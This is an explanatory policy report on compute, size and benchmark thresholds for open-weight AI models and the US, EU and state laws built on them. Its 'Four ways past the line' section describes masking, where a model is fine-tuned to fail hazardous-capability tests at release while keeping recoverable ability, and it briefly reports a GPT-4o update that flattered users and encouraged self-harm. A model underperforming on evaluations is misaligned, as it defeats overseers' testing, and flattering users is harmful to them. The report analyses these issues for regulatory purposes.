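# Capability thresholds for open-weight AI models and how fine-tuning can evade them

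## What open weights are and what a threshold does

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Some laws and proposals place duties on models that pass a threshold, which may be an amount of computing, a size or a test score. Thresholds work poorly for open-weight models because people other than the developer can alter them. An altered copy may formally fall below the threshold but still have the ability that worried lawmakers, or be able to regain it easily.

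### Weights, training and release

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it does this. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, so engineers report both total and active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion for each token.

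In pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage and that developers struggle to remove it later. Engineers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far fewer examples and with far less compute. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the same style.

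The finished weights are a set of files. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and lets customers send in questions, so it can watch for misuse, block accounts, filter answers and change the model at any time. The developer of an open-weight model uploads the files to a site such as Hugging Face and cannot control the copies people download. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. After the company updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because taking down the original page would not affect the copies people already have. A developer can ship a filter alongside the weights, but users can leave it switched off.

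The last chance to hold a model back therefore comes before its weights are uploaded. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site. On 23 July, four days before that deadline, the British and American government testing institutes, AISI and CAISI, published their joint findings in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

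A derivative is a model made from another model's weights. K2 Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates, is a derivative of Alibaba's Qwen. The National Law Review reports that Qwen models are the base for roughly 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face. Distillation gets a similar result without using the original model's weights. For example, a company might put a million questions to a rival's closed model and train its own model on the answers. Unlearning is training that aims to remove a particular piece of knowledge. For example, a developer might train a model until it answers questions about dangerous viruses no better than chance.

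### The parts of a threshold

A threshold is a rule that specifies what to measure, where the line is, and what follows for a model above it. For example, a law could require developers to get a licence before publishing the weights of any model that solves more than half of a fixed set of hacking exercises. Such a set is a benchmark, meaning a standard collection of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Britain's AI Security Institute uses a benchmark of 70 short cyber tasks, which range from problems for a technically minded novice to problems for an expert with ten years' experience.

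The consequences of crossing a threshold range from a duty to notify an office to an outright ban. One of the stricter rules, a US export rule of January 2025, required a licence to send the weights of advanced closed models to any country, though officials announced four months later that they would not enforce it. A threshold is meant to leave everyone below it alone, which matters a good deal for open weights because students, small firms and safety researchers depend on models they can run and take apart themselves.

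The quantity a threshold measures is easy to confuse with the harm the law aims to prevent and the capability that would help someone cause it. For example, the harm might be criminals shutting down a hospital's computers, and the capability might be finding a flaw in software and writing a program that exploits it. Nobody can measure the harm before it happens, and measuring the capability takes skilled testers and time. Lawmakers therefore often use a proxy, such as training compute, that is easy to count and tends to rise with capability.

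Training compute is only loosely related to capability. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The open-weight Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher on that index than the GPT-4 of March 2023, although by Epoch's estimates it took just over a quarter of the compute to train. It also scores about the same as xAI's closed model Grok 4, with less than an eightieth of the compute, if Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which it calls speculative, is roughly right. A compute threshold set between those two models would cover Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, despite their similar scores. A test score measures capability more directly, but it is still only a sample, taken on one day from one version of the model.

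### Four ways past the line

Modification can bring a model under a threshold in four ways, which have very different legal implications. A hypothetical model called Heron illustrates the differences. Heron took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and solves 62% of the hacking exercises. Its developer wants to publish it without applying for the licence.

In *removal*, the developer strips out the skill. Heron now solves 18% of the exercises, and when a well-funded outside team spends months trying to train the skill back in, it reaches 24%. The developer needs no licence, and the law still achieves its purpose, because the ability it targets is no longer in the files. This is compliance even if the developer acted only to avoid the paperwork, just as a brewer who takes the alcohol out of beer complies with a duty on alcohol. How often developers can achieve removal is a separate question. *International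 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the pre-training data holds up better than later treatment. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, since offensive and defensive skills are so closely linked.

*Masking.* The developer instead fine-tunes Heron to refuse the exercises or do them badly. The score is again 18%, and on the day of the test nobody can tell this Heron from the one that lost the skill. A week after publication, a stranger fine-tunes it on a few dozen worked examples, and it solves 60%. These numbers are invented, but Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. The law therefore relies on the wrong measure here, because the score at release is not a limit on what the weights can do.

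Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and Heron, an open-weight model, exceeds it. A software firm fine-tunes Heron for customer support using 10²¹ FLOP and publishes the result under a new name. If the law counts only the compute the firm used, the result is a new model at one ten-thousandth of the threshold, though it can still do nearly everything Heron can. The firm has hidden nothing and may not have meant to evade the law. The new model falls below the threshold only because the law leaves out the compute used to train Heron. A size threshold fails in the same way when someone removes part of a model and the smaller version keeps most of its ability.

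*Later training.* Suppose instead that Heron had originally solved only 45%. Its developer tests it honestly, finds it below the threshold and publishes it. Six months later, another team trains it on a large collection of exploits, and the retrained model solves 58%. Unlike the masked Heron, this one did not have the ability at release, so the test was accurate. But the law applied the test only once, and others could keep changing the model afterward.

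Later training can defeat the rule even if the law treats derivatives as models in their own right and the second team can apply for its own licence. A team that works privately, or in another country, will not volunteer for a test, and the original developer can no longer withdraw the model that team started from. With recounting and later training, and sometimes with masking, everybody involved may have obeyed the law. These are still failures of the rule because the capability it was written to control circulates without the duty that should have come with it.

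Let *s*(0) be the model's score as released, *s*(*b*) the best score anyone can reach with a budget *b* for further training, and *T* the threshold. An ordinary test checks only whether *s*(0) < *T*.

- After removal, *s*(*b*) stays below *T* for every budget short of what it would cost to build a comparable model from nothing.
- After masking, *s*(0) is below *T*, but *s*(*b*) passes it at a very small *b*.
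- With later training, *s*(*b*) also passes *T*, at a larger *b* that pays for new ability instead of uncovering an old one.
- With recounting, the ability never fell at all. Only the number on the form did.

A model's recoverable capability, *s*(*b*), is defined only for a stated budget *b*. This is awkward for a legislator, who would prefer a yes or a no, but it seems hard to avoid. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. "Removed" can therefore only mean that restoring the capability would exceed a given budget, and a law has to specify whose budget that is.

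### How closely open models follow closed ones

Measurements put open-weight models months behind the best closed ones. If the lag were many years, no open model would exceed a threshold set at the level of today's strongest systems for a long time, and questions about modified copies would be mostly academic.

Epoch AI has the most careful estimate of how far open-weight models lag in general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. This test is lenient, because the open-weight model had to come out ahead in only 5% of the resampled sets of scores. When Epoch required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Even that may be an underestimate, according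 to Epoch. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their makers tune them harder to the public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their strongest models.

Open-weight models seem to lag closed ones slightly more in cyber skills, which matter more for thresholds than general ability does. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well on the 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models from early and mid 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at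 its release, but found it still well short of the strongest closed US models. By October its successor, GLM-5.3, led open-weight models, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed it six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

The newest estimates disagree about whether open-weight models are falling further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores, and on 3 December it put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese laboratories to rent advanced chips abroad and closed developers are getting better at blocking distillation. It cites a widely used index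 on which the leading closed model scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because nine months is a projection and 93 days is a measurement. The lag in time can also stay short while the gap in points widens, if closed developers have just released a much stronger model.

The fairest estimate for 2026 seems to be that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months. The upper end is more believable for cyber skills and for tests that developers have not seen. Even if the lag were nine months, open-weight models would exceed a threshold set at the level of one spring's best closed models by the following spring.

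A model that trails the most capable ones can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the organisation's findings, includes a report of 29 October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks before the fixes had reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

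## Thresholds set by training compute and model size

Most laws that single out powerful AI models do so by training compute, largely because a developer can work it out before training begins.

### Why lawmakers count compute

Scaling laws link compute to ability. Researchers trained many models of different sizes and found that performance improves predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) calls this the bedrock of compute thresholds. In language models, a tenfold increase in compute, split sensibly between a larger model and more text, cuts the error in predicting the next token by a roughly constant proportion. That error is an average over every kind of text, so a legislator cannot use the curve to predict when a model will learn to write a working exploit. Still, if two models are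 built with similar methods, the one trained with a hundred times the compute will almost certainly be better at most tasks.

A developer chooses a model's size and the amount of training text before it reserves chips, so it knows roughly how much compute training will use months before there is a model to benchmark. California's legislature evidently valued this. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

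### How compute and size can disagree

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Here *C* is the compute in FLOP, *N* the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The six is the number of operations per active parameter per token. Running the model forward takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward through it to calculate how each weight should change takes about four more. The formula ignores some smaller uses of compute and counts only the tokens a model trains on. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem and the developer rewards the successful ones. Generating these attempts takes roughly another 2*N* operations per token, which the formula leaves out.

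Take an invented model with 50 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about an eighth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York, and slightly more than the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. The formula counts only the parameters used for each token, so the result would be the same if the model stored more than two trillion parameters but still used only 50 billion per token. The table compares this model with two other hypothetical ones.

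| Invented model | Parameters stored | Active per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 2.1 trillion | 50 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Sparse, stopped early | 2.1 trillion | 50 billion | 4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Dense (uses every parameter) | 500 billion | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

The dense model is less than a quarter of the size of the sparse one but takes ten times as much compute to train. A size threshold of two trillion parameters, the figure in China's draft export controls on model weights, would cover only the two sparse models, while a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover only the dense one. The size threshold also treats the model whose training stopped early the same as the one that finished, although the first was trained on only a tenth as much text.

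Neither compute nor parameter count fully describes a model. Engineers build sparse models because the extra stored parameters improve performance with little extra compute, so a compute count probably understates a sparse model's ability relative to a dense one. Size is also easier to check when weights are open, because anyone who downloads the files can count the parameters. The files don't show how many tokens the model was trained on, so to work out its training compute, outsiders have to rely on what the developer discloses or estimate it from the chips used and how long they ran. A group of Chinese scholars included both measures in the draft AI law they published in March 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos report that it would have covered foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) once they reached a certain level of compute, parameters or scale of use.

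### The American federal lines

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, introduced a threshold of 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" used in training. Developers of any model above it had to report to the federal government, including the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. Because the order counted integer operations, developers could not avoid the threshold by training with whole-number arithmetic. The threshold was to apply until the Commerce Department wrote more detailed technical conditions, and according to Pistillo and Villalobos, no known model had exceeded it by the end of 2024. Developers who planned to publish a model's weights had the same reporting duty but did not need permission to publish. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development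 and Use* lists it as defunct.

In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an export rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that put the weights of the most advanced closed models into a new export class, 4E091. The threshold was again 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). Exporters needed no licence for open weights, however much compute was used to train the model.

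As of mid-2026, 4E091 seems to have been on the books but unenforced, though commentators often describe it as withdrawn. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* adds that the under secretary in charge told enforcement staff not to enforce it. The press release did not repeal the rule, however. In February 2026 the bureau sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of the framework, but it withdrew that final rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). After the GAO decision in May, the law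 firm Pillsbury still wrote of the rule's "continued effectiveness" and reminded exporters that the government has five years to bring a case.

### The lines in force in Europe and the states

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, uses a lower figure and gives it less weight. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also decide that a model poses systemic risk on other grounds. The developer of a model classed as posing systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, track serious incidents and protect the model against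 theft and attack.

These duties have applied since August 2025 and cover open-weight models too. The Act exempts developers who publish under a free and open-source licence from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. The developer of the hypothetical sparse model, which used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in training, would therefore face the full set of duties unless it successfully rebutted the systemic-risk classification.

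Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law sets two tiers of obligations and defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer adds later.

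- Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short transparency report when it deploys the model, giving such things as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.
- A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It has to set its own capability thresholds there, summarise its risk assessments when it deploys a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

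SB 53 covers open-weight models, though it does not name them, because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification or copying. Uploading the weights of a frontier model therefore requires the same reports as selling access to it. The law does not require a licence, and no official can stop the upload. Parts of the law fit open weights poorly. For example, one kind of critical safety incident is an *unauthorised* modification of the weights that leads to death or injury, but most open-weight licences authorise users to modify the model.

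New York's RAISE Act now follows California closely. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Maldonado notes that the amendment removed a minimum training cost of $100 million and a provision on distilled models. The New York State Senate's amended text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same 10²⁶ threshold, $500 million tier and definition of "deploy" as California's law, so it treats uploading weights the same way. It is stricter in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new state office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and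 $3 million for later ones. Accredited New York universities are exempt when they do academic research. As of November 2026, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) still listed the effective date as 1 January 2027.

Illinois has adopted the figure in SB 315, Maldonado reports, and a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would write it into federal law. *The Frontier Act*, a separate July 2026 bill from Rep. Trahan's office, would do the same.

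The exact threshold matters a great deal for open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used just under half the training compute of the European threshold and about a twentieth of the American one. OpenAI must give California a risk summary for its largest closed models, but the compute threshold does not require one for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI cannot recall. The legislature seems to have anticipated this, since it states in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

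### Algorithmic progress

Scaling laws compare models built with similar methods, but methods improve over time. Better data, model designs and training recipes let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. For example, Kimi K2.5 outperforms the 2023 version of GPT-4 despite being trained with far less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and a 10²⁶ threshold would no longer cover the models that have it.

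Some of the savings come from model expansion, in which a developer trains a small model, adds new untrained parameters and continues training the larger model. Pistillo and Villalobos put the savings at 20 to 76% of the compute, depending on the method. They suggest lowering the threshold to match. When a developer has used expansion, the US threshold would fall from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁵, or to 2 × 10²⁵ if regulators wanted to be cautious. The logic is sound, but the policy would be hard to administer because regulators would need a discount for every compute-saving technique and would have to know which ones each developer had used.

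California's legislature considered a more general fix in 2024. An early draft of SB 1047, the stricter bill that preceded SB 53, would have covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. A model trained in 2027 with a fifth of that compute could have qualified. This measure is close to effective compute, which adjusts the raw count for better methods. The final version of the bill dropped the idea, probably because developers would have had to predict benchmark scores before training, which gives up much of the certainty that makes compute attractive as a threshold.

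More models are crossing the compute thresholds as training budgets grow, even though better methods let some capable models stay below them. About 20 models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, and Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to exceed 10²⁶, in February 2025, and Maldonado cites Epoch AI projections of roughly 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon impose audits and reports on developers whose models are nowhere near catastrophic. That objection is weaker for California's threshold than for Europe's, since the lower tier of SB 53 requires little more than a web page and incident reports. At least for open weights, the capable models that fall below the threshold seem to be the more serious problem.

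Some jurisdictions can update their thresholds faster than others as methods improve. The Commission can amend the European figure by delegated act, without passing a new law, and the AI Act names algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. In California, only the legislature can change the number. The California Department of Technology took public comments until June 2026 and must deliver its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that agencies can update a regulation far more easily than a legislature can update a statute, but that a statute has more democratic legitimacy and stands up better in court.

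### Computation at use

A model's performance also depends on how much computation goes into each answer. A user can have it reason at length, or try a problem a thousand times and keep the best attempt. None of the thresholds above includes this computation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that laws aimed at models miss how much of a modern system's capability comes from the computing power that runs it and from its scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and other models.

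Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how far extra inference compute can make up for less training compute. Their baseline is a model trained to get the best performance from its training compute, which roughly means increasing parameters (*N*) and training tokens in proportion. Training compute (*C*) then grows with *N*², so the compute needed to run the model grows with the square root of *C*. For a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP, they put the normal amount of inference compute at around 10¹¹ operations. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times that amount makes up for about 100 times less training compute. Gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and coding, where using 100,000 to a million times the normal amount makes up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

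On these figures, a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, could perform like one trained on 10²⁶ if its user ran it with 10¹⁴ operations instead of the usual 10¹¹. The estimate is rough. It relies on work from 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure such savings. Still, the results they cite show that computation at use can substitute for training compute. On one mathematics benchmark, ten times as many attempts helped about as much as five times the training compute. On a coding benchmark, increasing computation at use a thousandfold helped more than increasing training compute a hundredfold.

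Extra attempts help most when a good one is easy to recognise, which is probably why mathematics and coding benefit particularly. Hacking is similar, because an attacker can run an exploit and see whether it works.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators convert unusually high computation used to run a model into its training equivalent and add it to the model's training total. They say enforcement would be hard because someone could boost any of hundreds of models above 10²³ FLOP in this way. They add that developers may have little reason to try it, because a company that answers millions of questions a day cannot afford to spend a thousand times more on each.

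The developer of a closed model decides how much computation each customer gets, so a regulator can at least ask for the figure. With open weights, whoever downloads the files decides, so there is no figure to add when the model is released. The cost argument is also weaker for an attacker, who may need only one success. The Firefox attacks that Epoch AI reported cost about $1,000 each, which is far too much for a chatbot's answer but a low price for a working attack on a major browser.

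### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, treat compute as an "initial filter", an easy way to pick out models for closer examination. On this view, the threshold only has to direct scarce testers toward the models most likely to be dangerous, and their tests can then assess the danger. Pistillo and Villalobos likewise think lawmakers use compute mainly because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify such models in advance.

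This is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold covers harmless models. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do an evaluation or some paperwork, and in Europe it can argue for an exemption. A rougher threshold should trigger lighter initial duties, and California's experience fits this. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he questioned whether regulation should depend on the number of computations instead of a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold but much lighter duties.

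The defense that a compute threshold is only a first filter is weaker against the complaint that it misses dangerous models, because a model below the threshold never gets a closer look. The European rules address this by letting the Commission designate a model on other evidence, such as benchmark results, however little compute it took. California and New York define a frontier model solely by the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so no test result can bring a model trained with less compute under their laws.

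Because nobody can withdraw published weights, a filter for open-weight releases needs to miss very few dangerous models, even if it also catches many harmless ones. This favours a lower compute threshold where the first requirement for models above it is only testing. Pistillo and Villalobos count fewer than 20 organisations that had trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 that had trained one above 10²⁴. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered gpt-oss-120b while exempting almost every university and small firm. The number of organisations above it has surely grown since, and all of them would need someone to test their models.

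## Thresholds set by tests of what a model can do

A law can also impose duties for models that do well on direct tests of their abilities. Drafters have written such capability thresholds in four forms: a fixed score on one test, a set of scores that must all stay below a limit, a comparison with a reference model, and a finding by experts that a model has a dangerous ability.

### One score or several

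The invented licensing rule for Heron applies to any model that solves more than half of a set of hacking exercises. A fixed-score rule like this does not weaken as training methods improve, because it covers any model above the threshold, however little compute its developer used. But a developer who wants to avoid the licence only has to lower one score.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* as a template policy for companies whose models trail the leading ones. Under the policy, a company tests its models on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and on benchmarks more directly related to harm, such as questions about laboratory protocols and exercises in finding software flaws. It may treat a model as safe to release, with respect to catastrophic risks, only if the model scores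 below the threshold on every benchmark and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. If the model exceeds any threshold, the company must test it much more thoroughly.

METR left the thresholds blank for each company to fill in, but listed scores for comparison. On BioLP-Bench, one of the laboratory tests, the average expert scores 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scores 33%, and the older GPT-4o scores 20%.

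The word "every" makes the rule harder to evade. The rule still covers a model trained to fail hacking exercises if it exceeds the programming threshold. If the rule covered only models above *all* the thresholds, a developer could evade it by training the model to score below just one of them.

Using several tests also produces more false alarms. Suppose a model's true ability is slightly below the line on ten tests, and it has a 5% chance of scoring above the line on each by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, so the actual chance would be lower. False alarms are tolerable under METR's template because they lead only to a closer look, but they would be a serious problem under a law that banned publication.

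### Comparison with a reference model

An early draft of California's SB 1047, from May 2024, also covered models likely to match a reference model, which was a 2024 model above the 10²⁶ line. The clause, in the California Legislature's marked-up *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required "similar or greater performance" on commonly used benchmarks but did not name them. The state Senate passed this version by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

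The wording was vague. *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047*, a commentary that broadly supported the bill, asked whether a model had to match the weakest or the strongest 2024 model above the threshold, and on what date in 2024. A worse problem emerged later, when no known model had exceeded 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2024. Developers would have had to compare their models with one that, as far as anyone knows, did not exist.

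According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics instead worried that the clause would in time cover smaller models. The clause was more or less intended to do so. On 5 June, Senator Wiener, the bill's author, replaced it with a requirement that the training compute exceed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million.

The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, objected that this reversed the bill's direction, because $100 million buys more compute every year. He cited a rough estimate that 10²⁶ operations already cost about $70 million. At that price, the effective threshold would have started at about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations and risen as chips became cheaper.

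SB 1047 also let developers use a comparison to exempt a model before training it. They had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", and that it would have no greater general ability. This use of a reference model seems more workable, because the reference already exists and people have some experience of what it can do.

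A threshold can also be set relative to the strongest current models, so that it rises as they improve. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) defines frontier models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, and China's draft export controls set the threshold at a top-ten ranking. This approach keeps the number of covered models small. However, a model is no longer covered once stronger ones appear, even though it can do as much harm as before.

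### Expert judgement

SB 1047 defined a "hazardous capability" by the harm it could enable. One example was the ability to enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million of damage and would be significantly harder without the model. Benchmarks don't measure damage in dollars, so somebody has to judge from indirect evidence whether a model has reached that level.

METR's template describes a test that uses tasks easier than the dangerous one, which any model with the dangerous ability could almost certainly do. Evaluators try as hard as an attacker with the full weights would to make the model succeed, using better prompts, more tools and further training. If it still fails, they can conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability. The template also suggests trials in which people without expertise attempt safe tasks that resemble weapons work, some with the model's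 help and some without. If the evaluators cannot rule the ability out, the company has to add the protections that the ability would call for, or stop development and deployment until it can.

Experts can consider evidence that legislators didn't foresee, and a developer will find it hard to design a model to fall just below a threshold that nobody has set in advance. But the developer can't be sure what the experts will decide before it pays for training, two panels may disagree, and a court has little to check a panel's decision against.

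### Executive Order 14409

US Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, combines a test score with an official's decision. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities". It also required them to settle the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government networks, makes the determination after consulting other officials. The wording is unclear about whether this means setting the threshold, deciding which models exceed it, or both. Because the benchmark measures only cyber skills, a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not be covered.

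Being covered has few formal consequences for a model. The order required agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq (2026), which adds that the order has no criteria for choosing the partners. The order states that nothing in the section creates a mandatory licence for publishing or releasing a model.

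Testing a model in the 30 days before release suits open weights, but the developer can decline the test. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers don't take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

Outsiders do not know where the threshold is. The administration reportedly completed the scheme in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. The scheme was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as an unanswered question.

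### Two models restricted by name

Ten days after the president signed the order, and well before the benchmark was due, the Commerce Department restricted two models without any published threshold. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an "is-informed letter", in which the government tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented for AI models. Anthropic needed a licence before it could export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, or give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to them. Anthropic responded by disabling access to both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

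Bloomberg and Reuters both saw Lutnick's letter, but their accounts of his reasons differ somewhat. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions beyond citing laws on technology that foreign military intelligence could use (reprinted in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Reuters reported that risk as his reason and named China and Russia (carried by the Miami Herald, 2026). Both accounts could be true if Lutnick named a danger without explaining why these two models posed it. The Commerce Department never published the letter. Its under secretary for export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

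On 26 June, Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of named organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* refers to "diversion risks", meaning the chance that a product reaches people who should not have it. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, the National Law Review reports.

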